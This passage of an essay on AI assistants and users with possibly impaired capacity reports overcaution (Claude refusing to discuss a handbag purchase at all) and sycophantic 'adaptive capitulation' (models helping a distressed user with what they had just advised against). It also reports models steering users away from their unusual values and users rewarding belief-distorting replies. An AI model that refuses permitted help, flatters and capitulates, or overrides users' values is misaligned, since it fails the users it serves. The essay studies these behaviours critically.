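If the chance that she lacks capacity is 10 percent, for example, the expected loss from asking is (0.1 × 60) + (0.9 × 1), or 6.9 units. With these figures, asking is the best option whenever that chance is between about 2 and 47 percent. The assistant therefore doesn't have to know whether she is manic, only that she might be and that the harm would be serious.

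The figures are invented, and the result depends on whether questions and delays change what manic people do. If they made no difference, asking would only annoy the capable users. Refusing would look much better if it stopped everyone. Researchers would need to measure both effects before a company could rely on numbers like these.

An agent with access to her account could do more than a chatbot, such as asking for a second confirmation the next day before moving most of any user's savings. Because this rule would apply to everyone, the agent wouldn't have to judge her state of mind or single out people with a diagnosis, although some users would find the rule maddening. She should be able to turn it off in advance, but not at four in the morning in the middle of a transfer.

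She could also set a stricter rule while she is well, telling the agent to wait two days and message her brother if she tries to move more than a certain amount of money. This would be a small self-binding directive. It would cover money, which OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature does not, and she would choose the warning signs herself.

### How assistants behave now

Users may not reward an assistant for slowing them down. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 percent of the conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1 percent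 of those about software development.

The researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic, also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. They gave a thumbs up less often than average when they had acted on the AI's advice in a way that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message it had written and then regretting it. People can apparently tell when words don't sound like their own, but someone who has adopted a delusion doesn't see it as a mistake.

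A company that trained its assistant only to earn approval would therefore risk encouraging the wrong behaviour. The effect may be modest in practice. The researchers used 360 artificial prompts to test a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. It neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged replies that took over the user's judgement. Users' ratings also cover whole conversations, so they don't show that users would have disliked a more careful reply.

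The study's scale for users' vulnerability resembles a capacity assessment. It refers to "compromised decision-making capacity", and about one conversation in 300 reached the most severe level. But a language model rated the transcripts, and no clinician saw the users. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, where "moderate" counts as close to both "mild" and "severe". The scale may be good enough for counting conversations but not for deciding what any one person may do.

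*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether assistants ask questions and leave decisions to users. It ran 25 models through 3,000 artificial requests, 500 for each of six behaviours, and used another model to mark the replies. Three of the behaviours are relevant to the savings case.

| Behaviour | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing information | 24% | Four of the newest models scored 62 to 81%; 12 older ones scored under 10% |
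| Leaving an important decision to the user | 39% | Anthropic's models averaged 60%, Google's 43%, Meta's 30%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18% |
| Accepting a user's unusual values | 42% | Meta's models averaged 56%; Anthropic's averaged 25%, the lowest |

In the tests of important decisions, users asked the model to make a choice for them, such as whether to quit a job, and said they would act on the answer. A typical model hedged and then made a recommendation anyway. The improvement in asking questions is encouraging because it shows that companies can train models to ask them. However, the tests were about missing details, and a model that has learned to ask about a user's budget may still not ask whether the user has slept.

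The result on unusual values is a reason for caution about making assistants more protective. The artificial users had odd priorities, such as a strong preference for palindromes, and many models steered them towards conventional benefits like money. Saks's objection to the sliding scale applies here too, because people with unusual values would face the most resistance. The scores are rough. The marking model's ratings agreed only moderately with the average human rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the human raters agreed even less with one another.

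*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested how three models respond to a distressed user. In three messages, a 30-year-old says that she felt like she was dying that day, that people treat her as past her prime, and that a purchase or change might make them respect her. Lee ran each of three versions of the last message 100 times on each model, for 900 sessions in total. Nearly all the replies said that what she wanted would not solve the problem. The table shows how often the models still helped her get it or endorsed it as a way to gain status.

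| What the user asks for | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impressive luxury item | 0% | 74% | 98% |
| A way to meet someone famous | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Weight loss, perhaps with drugs or surgery | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Lee calls it "adaptive capitulation" when a model agrees that the world has treated the user unfairly, then uses this to justify helping with what it has just advised against. But an adult is entitled to buy a handbag while she is sad, and a model that tells her a handbag won't make her happy and then recommends one may have behaved quite well. Claude's refusal to discuss bags at all seems harder to defend, and Lee also criticises it for treating the user's goal as completely illegitimate. The sample is smaller than it sounds because each model answered only three different conversations, with settings that kept its replies as similar as possible.

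None of the models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude refused to help with a handbag as consistently as with surgery, while GPT helped with surgery more often than with the handbag. Doctors who use a sliding scale, by contrast, set a different threshold for an amputation than for a skin cream.

Lee proposes that a model should help but include one brief remark that leaves another explanation open, such as that the people around the user may be the problem. Nobody has yet tested whether this changes what users think. The remark seems about right for the woman buying the handbag, because it barely inconveniences her and she can return the bag. One sentence at the end of a reply would not be enough for the woman moving her savings at four in the morning, who needs the questions and a reason to wait until Friday.
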